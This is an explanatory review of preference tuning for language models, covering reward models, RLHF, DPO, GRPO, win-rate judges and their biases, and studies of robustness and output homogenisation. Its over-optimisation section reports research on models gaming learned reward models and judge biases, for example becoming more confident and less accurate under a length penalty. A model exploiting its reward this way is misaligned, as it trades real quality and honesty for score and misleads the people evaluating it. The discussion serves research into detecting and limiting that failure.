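# Robustness and output diversity as criteria for judging how language models are aligned

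## How are models tuned on preferences, and what does the usual score measure?

In preference tuning, developers adjust a language model using judgments of which of two answers is better. It is a standard technique for alignment, which means making a model's answers fit what people want. Researchers mostly judge the result by a preference score, which is any measure of how much people, or a model standing in for them, favour the tuned model's answers. They now also use two other criteria. Robustness is whether the gain holds on kinds of input that the training data did not contain, and output diversity is whether the tuned model still gives varied answers. Both address gaps in the preference score that result from how tuning and scoring work.

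### From text prediction to a reward model

A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a token being a word or a piece of one. To answer a prompt *x*, it draws a first token, appends it, draws the next one given everything so far, and continues until the answer *y* is complete. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the steps:

$$\pi(y\mid x)=\prod_t \pi(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})$$

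The model is therefore a probability distribution over answers, and each answer is a sample from it. Take the prompt "How do I get red wine out of a cotton shirt?" Answer A says, in two sentences, to blot the stain, then rinse it in cold water and soak it in detergent before washing. Answer B gives the same advice at three times the length, with headings and bullet points. A model may give either answer, or one of many others.

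Temperature is a setting that sharpens or flattens this distribution during sampling. At temperature *T*, the sampler raises each next-token probability to the power 1/*T* and rescales the results to sum to one. If two tokens have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, a temperature of 1 leaves them unchanged, 0.5 changes them to about 0.94 and 0.06, and 2 changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. At temperatures near zero, the sampler almost always picks the most likely token.

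A base model, trained only to predict text, may continue the wine question with three more questions, as if from a laundry forum, because that is also plausible text. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, call this an objective mismatch, because the model is trained to capture the statistics of language while the user wants a useful answer. The usual first remedy is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model on prompts with example answers, raising the probability of each answer token by token so that the model learns to imitate them. If answer A is the example, A and answers like it become more likely. But SFT data contain only answers to copy, so they don't show what makes A better than B, and for some aims, such as being funny, nobody can write the criterion down.

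Preference data supply comparisons instead. An annotator reads A and B and picks one, say A, which becomes the winner *y<sub>w</sub>* while B becomes the loser *y<sub>l</sub>*. A reward model turns many such choices into a score: it takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number *r*(*x*, *y*). Developers usually fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, which ties the chance of a choice to the difference between two scores:

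$$P(y_w \succ y_l\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability over all the pairs. If A scores 1.4 and B scores 0.4, the predicted chance that a person picks A is 73%. If annotators split 60 to 40 in favour of A, the best-fitting difference in scores is about 0.41. Predictions depend only on these differences, so adding the same number to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction. As Lamparth, Fein and colleagues note in *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), comparisons therefore determine the reward only up to a constant for each prompt.

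A reward model learns from a limited set of comparisons but must also score answers unlike any in that set. Chaudhari and colleagues stress that these scores can be wrong. Such errors matter little when the model only scores ordinary answers, but much more when training optimizes for the highest score.

### Four ways to use the preferences

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), prompts, a reward model and a starting model go in, and a tuned model comes out. The starting model, typically the product of SFT, also serves as the reference model. Training runs in a loop: the current model samples an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm shifts probability towards answers that did better than expected. The commonest algorithm in early work was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each step and trains a helper network to estimate what reward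 to expect. The quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb E_{x}\Big[\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over the tuned model's own answers, of the logarithm of the ratio between each answer's probability under the tuned model and its probability under the reference model. If tuning makes answer B ten times as likely, the penalty subtracts beta times ln 10 from the reward each time the model gives B. That is 0.23 when beta is 0.1, and B's reward must be high enough to offset it. A small beta therefore permits large departures from the reference model. A reward model with a wide range of scores does too, because, as Lamparth and colleagues point out, multiplying all rewards by a constant has the same effect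 as dividing beta by it.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) pursues much the same objective without the helper network. For each prompt it samples a group of *G* answers, obtains their rewards, and gives each answer an "advantage" relative to the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)+\eta}$$

Here η is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Four answers to the wine question with rewards of 1, 1, 3 and 3 have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, so their advantages are −1, −1, +1 and +1. Training makes the last two answers more likely and the first two less likely. Four answers with equal rewards would produce no reward signal.

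Direct preference optimisation (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor fresh answers. Preference pairs and a reference model go in, and a tuned model comes out. The KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, and from it one can work out the reward that any tuned model implies: beta times the logarithm of its probability for an answer over the reference model's, up to a shift that cancels in a comparison. DPO puts these implied rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss:

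$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose training has doubled the probability of A and halved that of B. With beta at 0.1, the difference in implied reward is only 0.14 and the implied chance of preferring A is 53%, so the loss keeps raising A's probability relative to B's. DPO is called "offline" because it trains on a fixed set of pairs, while PPO and GRPO are "online" because they train on answers the current model has just produced.

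Best-of-N sampling does not tune the language model. It draws N answers to a prompt and returns the one with the highest reward. This requires extra computation for every reply, but the method's distance from the original model has a simple formula. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use KL = ln N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 1.8 for 16 samples and about 6 for a thousand.

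### Win rates and their judges

A win rate is the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers a model's answer to an alternative, written by another model or a person. In *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) paired each tuned model's output with a reference text from the dataset, in random order, and had GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, choose the better one. On summaries of Reddit posts, the open-weight model Llama-3.1-8B won about 60% of comparisons after SFT and about 90% after SFT followed by DPO. These percentages would have been different with other comparison texts, and might have been different with another judge.

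Human judges are the original standard, but they are slow and expensive, and most published win rates now come from a language model with written instructions. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 such judges, among them several frontier models from early 2026, with expert verdicts on MT-Bench, a widely used set of paired answers. Leaving out pairs that the experts called ties, the judges matched the experts 79% to 85% of the time. Cohen's kappa, which corrects agreement for what chance would produce, was much lower, between 0.38 and 0.51:

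$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where *p<sub>o</sub>* is observed agreement and *p<sub>e</sub>* the agreement expected by chance. Norman and colleagues read the difference as a measure of how far raw agreement flatters judges. Chance cannot explain all of it, though. On an evenly split choice between two answers, 85% agreement works out at a kappa of 0.70. The rest probably comes from ties, which their agreement figure leaves out and their kappa apparently does not.

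People also disagree with one another, so a judge's agreement rate should be compared with the rate between people. For the helpfulness of forum answers, Karouzos and colleagues found that their judge agreed with individual annotators 62% to 80% of the time, while annotators agreed with each other an average of 69% of the time on one forum and 77% on the other. They used only 60 items per forum, and kappa values were mostly low. On the quality of arguments, *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) reports that a model judge matched the majority of human raters 72.0% of the time, while pairs of people agreed only 56.0% of the time, although a majority is easier to match than one person. Model judges did much worse on adverts placed inside answers. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), a majority vote of eight model judges matched the human label (A, B or tie) only about half the time.

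Much of the disagreement between model judges seems to be about what matters in an answer. In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 21 model judges some 50,000 pairs of answers from 17 datasets. The judges agreed with the datasets' reference labels 66.5% of the time on average, and with each other 74% of the time. The researchers also collected separate verdicts on 87 attributes, such as clarity and level of detail. Even when two judges chose different winners, they agreed in 85.9% of the analysed comparisons about which answer had more of a given attribute, excluding two judges with a strong bias towards one position. Agreement was lower on some attributes that count heavily, such as factual accuracy (64.2%). Two judges can agree that answer B is more detailed and answer A more direct, yet choose different winners. A model's win rate therefore depends partly on whether its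 answers tend to have the attributes that the particular judge weights most heavily.

### What one average leaves out

A win rate on one kind of prompt doesn't show how a model will perform on another kind. The DPO model that won 90% of comparisons on Reddit posts won 58% on news articles, for which its training data contained no preferences.

The usual score is an average, so it also doesn't show how much a model's answers vary. Imagine one model that returns answer A to the wine question every time, and another that alternates between A and several equally good methods. If the judge reads one answer per prompt, the two models get the same score. Karouzos and colleagues found a related problem across prompts. They trained models on preference pairs in which a larger model's answer always counted as the winner, and win rates on news summaries rose to around 80%. But the DPO version began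 summaries of unrelated articles with "The article discusses" and followed it with the same sequence of stock phrases. This pattern appeared in about 10% of the summaries, compared with about 0.2% of those written by people. The judge couldn't detect the repetition because each summary read well on its own and it never saw two of the model's summaries together.

Individual verdicts can change while the average score barely moves. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare fixed answers from two models on the 500 prompts of Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests. Three runs with identical instructions gave scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100, but between any two runs an average of 21.2% of prompts moved between win, tie and loss. Replacing the judge with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the score by only 0.2 points but changed the outcome on 38.3% of prompts. Claude Sonnet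 4.5 changed 35.0% and lowered the score by 4 points. Each replacement judge was run only once. The average may be good enough for ranking two models that are far apart. But a one-point lead on a test of this size is no larger than the difference between identical runs, and single verdicts used as new training labels carry all of this noise.

Tuning can exploit bias in a judge, which doesn't tend to cancel out as noise does. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five model judges pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one in markdown, the notation for headings, bold type and bullet points. Four of the five strongly favoured markdown. On a subsample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, whereas two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average. A model judge might therefore prefer answer B to answer A only because B has bullet points.

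The evidence on length is less consistent. In Soumik's tests, Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models favoured padded answers, GPT-4o was close to neutral, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned towards shorter ones. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict in any of their 21 judges. Soumik lengthened answers while keeping their content roughly constant, whereas Norman and colleagues used existing answers, in which length varies along with everything else. Soumik's method is closer to what happens when training pushes a model towards longer answers, but the test included only 50 pairs.

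### Over-optimisation

The classic demonstration that a model can gain score while losing quality comes from Gao and colleagues in 2022. Human labels were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they let a large "gold" reward model play the part of the human. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, from which they trained smaller proxy reward models. They then optimised a language model against a proxy, by PPO or by best-of-N, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose at first, reached a peak and fell. Writing *d* for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, they fitted the gold score with

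$$R_{\text{best-of-N}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

where α and β are fitted constants (this β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty). The first curve peaks at *d* = α/2β, and every further step away from the starting model costs true quality. Gao and colleagues fixed the best-of-N formula on data up to 1,000 samples and then checked its prediction at up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty acted much like stopping early: it did not raise the gold score attainable at a given distance, although they warn that this result may depend on their settings.

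The fall in the true score is surprising because random noise in the proxy wouldn't be enough to cause it. If the proxy were the true score plus independent, normally distributed noise, part of the gain from optimisation would be noise, in proportion to the noise's variance, but the true score would still rise. A decline requires errors concentrated in the answers that optimisation favours. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible answers. Two are common, with acceptability of 0.9 and 0.6, and the reward model ranks them correctly. The third appears 2% of the time and has an acceptability of only 0.4, but a spurious feature gives it the highest reward. The reward model looks sound on ordinary samples because the third answer is so rare, but strong optimisation makes that answer common.

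Later work has found the same problem in methods other than PPO. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4 win rates as the gold score and found that DPO and related methods also over-optimise, even though they have no proxy reward model to exploit. Gao's curve for reinforcement learning fits these methods well. Correcting for length did not fix the problem and may have made it worse. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) calls the problem unavoidable as long as the reward is a learned model.

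Optimising an imperfect proxy does not always end in decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that it can also produce steady improvement, an immediate fall, or a fall followed by a recovery. A reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking stays the same. Harm depends on whether the errors affect the kinds of answers that optimisation favours, and nobody can check that on a fixed set of old answers.

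Lamparth and colleagues show how this defeats a repair that seemed to work. They tuned a small Llama model with GRPO and subtracted a penalty for length from the reward. The answers became shorter, as intended, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions held. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the repair had shifted the bias from length to confidence. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers, including win rate, can distinguish a repair that works from one that only shifts the bias. None of the 30 published repairs they examined came with the evidence needed to make that distinction. They recommend measuring the answers the tuned model actually produces and tracking several features of those answers at once.

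## Why also ask whether a method is robust and its outputs varied?

Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking several features of a tuned model's answers, but researchers still have to choose which ones. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) chose robustness to new kinds of input and variety of output, which earlier work had neglected. Almost all earlier studies of RLHF had tested models on the same kind of inputs as the training data. The few that reported a loss of variety had used simple measures of word overlap in particular settings.

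### Prompts outside the training data

Developers tune a model on a limited collection of prompts, but users type whatever they need. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) took 37,426 short English queries from a public log of ChatGPT conversations and, starting from about a hundred examples, defined 17 categories of open-ended request by hand. When GPT-4o applied these categories to all the open-ended queries, it added 314 more. A preference dataset assembled in advance will probably also miss many kinds of request.

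Tuning can also teach a model habits that only suit familiar prompts. Suppose annotators compare summaries of Reddit posts and tend to prefer those that state what advice the poster wants. A reward model trained on their choices may score such sentences highly, and tuning will then make the language model produce them. This improves summaries of Reddit posts, but a news article has no poster asking for advice, so the same habit is useless or harmful there. Karouzos and colleagues' model had a much lower win rate on news articles, which shows that large drops occur, although part of the drop may only mean that the news summaries it had to beat were better.

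Kirk and colleagues measure the drop as a generalisation gap, which is performance on inputs like the training data minus performance on inputs of a different kind. They also point out that good results on new prompts could come from the model's size or the breadth of its training data rather than the tuning method. Attributing the results to the method requires comparing models that start from the same base model and differ only in their tuning.

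Collecting preferences on more kinds of prompt helps, but annotation is expensive, and new users keep making requests that the data doesn't cover. How much robustness matters depends on the use, however. A company that only summarises one kind of document, and has preference data for it, can safely ignore the generalisation gap.

### Four reasons to want varied answers

The most familiar reason to want varied outputs is that creative work and brainstorming need them. A person who asks for ten café names wants ten different names, and a person who rejects a first draft wants a second that differs in more than wording. Such requests are common. Of the open-ended queries that Jiang and colleagues collected, 58.0% asked for creative writing of some kind and 15.2% asked for ideas (a query could fall under both).

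The same need arises with some questions that sound purely factual. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026), in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, asked leading models ten times to prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers. Mathematicians have published at least 200 proofs, but the models gave only Euclid's. When asked 100 times to write about a famous physicist, they named about 6% of the people on Wikipedia's list, most often Einstein. Each answer was acceptable, but a student who sees only Euclid's argument learns just one of several available techniques and may not know there are others to ask for. When explicitly asked for alternatives, the models gave some of the missing answers, though far from all.

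Another reason is that developers and users often draw many samples in order to find one good one, as in best-of-N sampling. Kirk and colleagues mention red teaming as well, where a model generates test prompts in the hope that some will expose a fault in another model. Suppose one model solves every problem in a set on 20% of its attempts, while a second gives the same answer each time and is right on 20% of the problems. On a single attempt they score the same. If *p* is the chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

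$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With ten attempts, the first model reaches 89% and the second stays at 20%. This advantage requires a way to recognise the good answer, such as a test that a program must pass. Measured gains from repeated sampling are less regular than in this example because real problems differ in difficulty.

Variety may also be needed to represent people who disagree. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, a model that always gives A never gives the minority the answer they prefer. Such splits are common on open-ended questions. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 ratings for each of 750 answers and 25 choices for each of 500 pairs of answers, and the raters often disagreed. Scores from reward models and model judges correlated less closely with the average human rating on answers that divided the raters, and on answers of similar quality. Part of this drop is statistical,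 because a correlation tends to fall when the average human ratings in a group of answers are close together, even if the scoring model is just as accurate.

The disagreement can also get lost before any training begins. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that many leading models' answers vary much less than people's preferences do. When all the candidate answers reflect the same values, annotators with other values can't choose one that reflects theirs, so standard methods can't learn their preferences. Changing how the candidates were sampled helped. However, more variety doesn't guarantee representation. Kirsten and colleagues treat the range of valid answers and the range of groups represented as separate properties, since a model can mention every group and still leave out most of what each group knows.

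The last reason is that if millions of people ask the same few models their questions, what they write and believe may become more alike, even if each person gets a useful answer. Some scholars fear a "knowledge collapse", in which people gradually lose access to less common facts and views.

Robustness, creative work and repeated sampling all concern how useful one model is to the person using it, and researchers can test them with that model alone. Representation concerns how well a model serves a whole population, so it is partly a social question, while the effect on the public is entirely a social question. That effect depends on two conditions, both of which must hold. Different models must give similar answers, because otherwise people could get variety by using another model, and people must use those answers in a way that makes their own work more alike. Researchers need separate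 evidence for each condition.

### Do different models give the same answers?

Jiang and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts from more than 70 models, and reported detailed results for 25 of those models. They used a temperature of 1 and excluded only the least likely tokens. They compared answers using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for texts with similar meanings. The similarity of two embeddings is close to 1 for near-paraphrases. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same motto for a self-help page, word for word, although models from the same developer are the most likely to give matching answers.

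The best-known example from Jiang and colleagues is the prompt "Write a metaphor about time". They plotted 1,250 answers from 25 models in two dimensions. Most fell in a region around "time is a river", and a smaller group compared time to a weaver. They call this convergence an "Artificial Hivemind".

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the time experiment with 15 newer models and reanalysed 2,150 of the original answers, from 43 models. The river comparison appeared in 80.5% of the new answers and 90.2% of the old ones. They did not find the second cluster: weaving appeared in only 3.3% of the old answers, and the rest were spread thinly over many other comparisons. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

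Their more damaging criticism is about what counts as similar. Jiang and colleagues compared their results with the similarity between answers to different prompts, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. But any two answers to the same prompt share a subject and much of their vocabulary. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured pairs of answers that responded to one prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8. In the original data, about 61% of all same-prompt pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. So models do converge, but a good part of the reported similarity comes from answering the same question. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* is more careful than the version these critics quote. It describes two regions that stand out in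 the plot and says that the cross-prompt figure is not a matched baseline.

Rewording the prompt also made the most common idea less frequent. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose, its share fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a labelling model could classify. But the number of distinct ideas didn't rise significantly, and nobody checked whether the new metaphors were good.

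Neither group of researchers had a usable sample of human answers. This is a serious gap, because people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and a model that does so may only be copying them faithfully. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot with paid volunteers but dropped it because they suspected most submissions came from language models.

In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 22 models and 102 people three standard creativity tests, one of which asks for unusual uses of objects such as a fork or a book. The short, fixed-format answers made it easier to compare ideas separately from writing style. For the statistical tests, they kept only one model from each of seven developers so that similarities between models from the same developer would not inflate the result. The models were individually at least as original as the people, but their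 answers were much more alike than the human answers were. A standing instruction to be more creative narrowed this difference only slightly. The study is better evidence of convergence than the river metaphor, though it used artificial tasks and models that are now old.

### Are chatbots narrower than web search?

*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Copenhagen, looked at statements of fact rather than metaphors, which are a small part of what people ask for. The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop, using 200 different wordings for each topic. Each model answered each prompt twice, once from its training alone and once with passages from web pages added to the prompt, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). This produced 1.7 million responses.

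Llama 3.1 70B then split the responses into about 70 million separate claims. A smaller model grouped claims that implied each other, so that two wordings of one fact counted as one. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of all claims that belong to group *i*, the diversity score is

$$D=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

A source that makes 100 different claims equally often scores 100, but it scores much lower if it repeats a few of them most of the time. Wright and colleagues trimmed the samples to the same estimated level of completeness before comparing them, because larger samples contain more rare claims.

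The top 40 Google results for a topic had an average diversity score of 3,110. GPT-5, the most varied model, scored 2,621, so search was 18.7% more diverse. The University of Copenhagen's press release, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), describes GPT-5 as at least 18.7% less varied than Google, but the difference in that direction is 15.7%. Wright and colleagues regard the gap as a minimum because the sample of search results was too incomplete to show their full variety. Most models scored far below GPT-5. A statistical estimate across all models put answers from training alone at about 940, with retrieval adding about 660.

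Newer models were more varied than older ones in every family except Qwen, with the largest jumps for Google's Gemma 3 and for GPT-5. This less publicised finding is hard to reconcile with the idea that language models are becoming steadily more uniform. Small models also scored higher than large ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so repeat the same material. Small models may also score higher because they tend to make more factual errors, and the score counts distinct claims whether or not they are true.

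Wright and colleagues also compared the models' claims about topics tied to eight countries with Wikipedia in English and in the local language. The claims reflected the English pages significantly more for five countries, and they didn't reflect the local pages more for any country. A total score could therefore rise while the claims still represented little local knowledge.

The comparison with search concerns what a large group of people might see collectively. No one person reads 40 web pages on K-pop or asks about it in 200 ways, and someone who reads only the first search result may see less than someone who reads one long chatbot answer.

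None of these studies shows that preference tuning caused the similarity. Jiang and colleagues list pretraining data, alignment, memorisation and contamination with text from other models as possible causes, but don't choose among them. Wright and colleagues tested only instruction-trained models, and Wenger and Kenett compared finished models with people. Finding the cause requires testing the same model before and after each stage of training.

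### Do people's ideas become more alike?

Padmakumar and He (2023), in *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, ran an experiment that comes closer to both questions because it included a base model. They hired 38 experienced writers to produce 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as the most important things students learn at school. In each session, a writer produced three essays on different topics: one alone, one with GPT-3, a base model, and one with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had tuned with human feedback. When working with a model, writers could press a key to see five possible continuations. They had to do this at least five times per essay but could reject all the suggestions. They accepted one about 70% of the time, and the models wrote roughly a third of the text.

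Padmakumar and He had a language model reduce each essay to its key points, then measured how much these overlapped with the key points of other essays on the same topic. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average overlap was 0.1536 for writers working alone, 0.1578 with GPT-3 and 0.1660 with InstructGPT. Only the InstructGPT group differed significantly from the others. When they grouped similar key points together, 79.2% were distinct in the solo essays, 77.9% with GPT-3 and 73.8% with InstructGPT. These percentages depend on how strict the grouping is, but InstructGPT was lowest at every setting.

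The effect is real but small, an increase in overlap of about 8% over working alone. It came almost entirely from text that InstructGPT supplied. Its five suggestions resembled each other more than GPT-3's did, while the parts that the writers composed themselves were as varied as before. The experiment therefore found no evidence that people had begun to think alike, although that might take longer use of a model than the experiment allowed. It also can't isolate the effect of preference tuning, because InstructGPT had learned from example answers too.

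Merely seeing a model's ideas may have the opposite effect. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) asked more than 800 people from over 40 countries to think of creative uses for objects such as a tyre. Participants first saw examples from earlier participants, in some conditions mixed with ideas from ChatGPT. Their own answers then became examples for later participants, which let the researchers watch ideas spread. When the examples included many ChatGPT ideas, people's answers differed more from each other, and the variety also grew faster. Including only a few had no such effect. Neither amount made people's ideas more creative.

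The two experiments probably got different results because they studied different activities. Padmakumar and He's writers put the model's words into their essays, while Ashkinaze and colleagues' participants had to come up with something of their own. The comparison groups also differed. People who see only each other's ideas can keep producing similar ones, and ideas from outside may add variety even if those ideas are themselves fairly similar. Wenger and Kenett describe a further experiment, by Doshi and Hauser, in which writers who took ideas from GPT-4 produced stories that were individually more creative but more alike, so the risk does seem to come from active use. There is good evidence that using a model can make a set of texts more uniform, but the larger fear that a whole society's knowledge will shrink is still a projection from short experiments.

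### When people want the same answer

Everyone who asks for the maximum daily dose of paracetamol should get the same number each time. Wenger and Kenett chose creativity tests partly because good models ought to agree on factual questions. Even Kirsten and colleagues, who argue for more variety, say that a standard answer is often the useful one. Their example of a question with a closed set of answers is a request for the 2025 Nobel Prize winners, for which the only good response is the complete list.

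Closed-ended questions are a sizeable minority of what people ask. GPT-4o classed 8,817 of Jiang and colleagues' queries as closed-ended, about a quarter of those it labelled open or closed. A method that made every answer more varied would make a model worse at all the closed-ended ones. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) warns that existing remedies for homogenization often ignore this distinction, and proposes judging variety separately for each type of task.

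A single prompt can call for both variety and consistency. In the earlier wine-stain question, a user may welcome several methods but needs every answer to be right about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. Consistent answers can also be wrong. If a model gives the same wrong dose every time, a user who asks again to check will only become more confident in the error.

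## Do preference-tuned models hold up in settings they were not trained on?

Researchers test robustness by tuning a model on one kind of input, such as Reddit posts, and scoring it on another, such as news articles. Inputs similar to the training data are called in-distribution, and inputs of a different kind are called out-of-distribution. In the main experiments so far, preference-tuned models usually outperformed models that had only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on out-of-distribution inputs. It is much less clear whether their performance drops less than that of SFT models when the inputs change, and the answer can depend on which of three measures a study uses.

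### Three measures that can disagree

The simplest measure is a model's win rate on out-of-distribution inputs. The generalisation gap is how far that rate falls below the in-distribution win rate. Both measures usually compare the model's outputs with reference texts. The third measure is the change in head-to-head win rate, for which a judge compares two tuned models directly on both kinds of input. If a model wins a larger share of comparisons on out-of-distribution inputs than on in-distribution ones, it has held up better than the other model.

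Suppose an SFT model's answers beat a reference text 40% of the time on Reddit posts and 35% on news articles, while an RLHF model's answers beat it 60% and 50% of the time. RLHF does better in both settings, but its win rate drops more on news articles, by 10 points rather than 5. Now suppose that in direct comparisons RLHF beats SFT 62% of the time on Reddit posts and 66% on news articles. By this measure RLHF is more robust. Both results can hold because a direct comparison also picks a winner when both answers are worse than the reference text, or when both are better.

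The gap has other weaknesses. A model that loses every comparison everywhere has a gap of zero. The same drop in a model's score also changes its win rate by different amounts, depending on the starting win rate. Under the Bradley-Terry model, lowering the score by 1 relative to the reference texts reduces a win rate of 50% to 27%, but one of 90% only to 77%. The difficulty of the reference texts also affects the gap, and not equally for every model. In tests by Karouzos and colleagues, the base model Llama-3.1-8B, before any tuning, won 45% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 16% on news, a gap of 29 points. OLMo-3-7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had a gap of less than 3 points on the same texts.

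Someone choosing a model for new inputs should therefore look first at the out-of-distribution win rate. The gap between that and the in-distribution win rate helps estimate how much a test on familiar inputs would overstate performance elsewhere.

### RLHF against supervised fine-tuning

Kirk and colleagues used all three measures in their 2023 study. They started from LLaMA 7B, a base model from Meta, and compared SFT, SFT followed by RLHF with PPO, and best-of-16 sampling from the SFT model. Best-of-16 uses the same reward model as RLHF but no reinforcement learning, so including it helps to separate the effects of the two.

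For summarisation, Kirk and colleagues trained models on about 120,000 Reddit posts with summaries and about 64,000 human comparisons, then tested them on other Reddit posts and on news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. For instruction following, they used existing models from AlpacaFarm, a public project that trains on machine-written instructions. They tested these models on new instructions of the same kind and on two out-of-distribution sets, AlpacaEval and Sequential Instructions. AlpacaEval combines requests from several public datasets. Sequential Instructions, which the researchers generated themselves, contains requests with several steps, such as summarising the history of the Cold War, explaining its outcome and discussing its significance today. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with ones written by people, and their responses to instructions with those of an older OpenAI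 model. The researchers chose the training settings for the summarisation models using only in-distribution data, because a developer can't tune a model on requests it hasn't received yet.

RLHF and best-of-16 both had higher win rates than SFT on every test set, familiar or new. Best-of-16 did better than RLHF on summarization but worse on instruction following.

The generalisation gaps were less favourable to RLHF. RLHF, best-of-16 and SFT had similar gaps between Reddit and news, and between AlpacaFarm and AlpacaEval. RLHF had a clear advantage only on Sequential Instructions, the hardest change. On AlpacaEval, the head-to-head results differed from the gaps, as RLHF and best-of-16 both had win rates against SFT about 3.5 points higher than on the familiar instructions.

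Kirk and colleagues suggest that RLHF may have a larger advantage when inputs differ more from the training data, which could explain why it works well in chatbots. This is plausible, but it depends on one test set. They also note that RLHF models tend to write longer answers. Requests with several parts may favour longer answers, so the result might reflect how the models handle multi-step requests more than how they handle unfamiliar ones in general.

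Best-of-16 and SFT had the same gap between Reddit and news summaries, and the reward model's accuracy may explain why. It agreed with human choices on 75.8% of Reddit pairs and 71.6% of news pairs. But people also agree with each other less often on news, about 66% of the time against 70% on Reddit, which lowers the highest accuracy any reward model could reach. Kirk and colleagues conclude that the reward model may not have got any worse. If it selects equally well in both settings, best-of-16 should lose only as much as the SFT model that produces its samples. However, these accuracy figures come from an existing collection of summary pairs, and picking the best of 16 summaries from one model could be harder.

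The choice of judge may also have affected the comparison. Two human labellers checked GPT-4's verdicts on 25 inputs for each model in each setting:

| Win rate against reference summaries | Reddit | News | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SFT, judged by GPT-4 | 40% | 8% | 32 |
| RLHF, judged by GPT-4 | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| SFT, judged by people | 40% | 30% | 10 |
| RLHF, judged by people | 48% | 30% | 18 |

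SFT has the larger generalization gap when GPT-4 judges the outputs, but RLHF has the larger gap when humans judge them, and the human judges found no difference between the two models on news. With only 25 inputs per cell, chance could easily produce this reversal. Kirk and colleagues consider the agreement between GPT-4 and humans good because GPT-4 matched individual human labels about 70% of the time, roughly as often as people match each other. But that level of agreement still leaves room for doubt about which method has the smaller gap.

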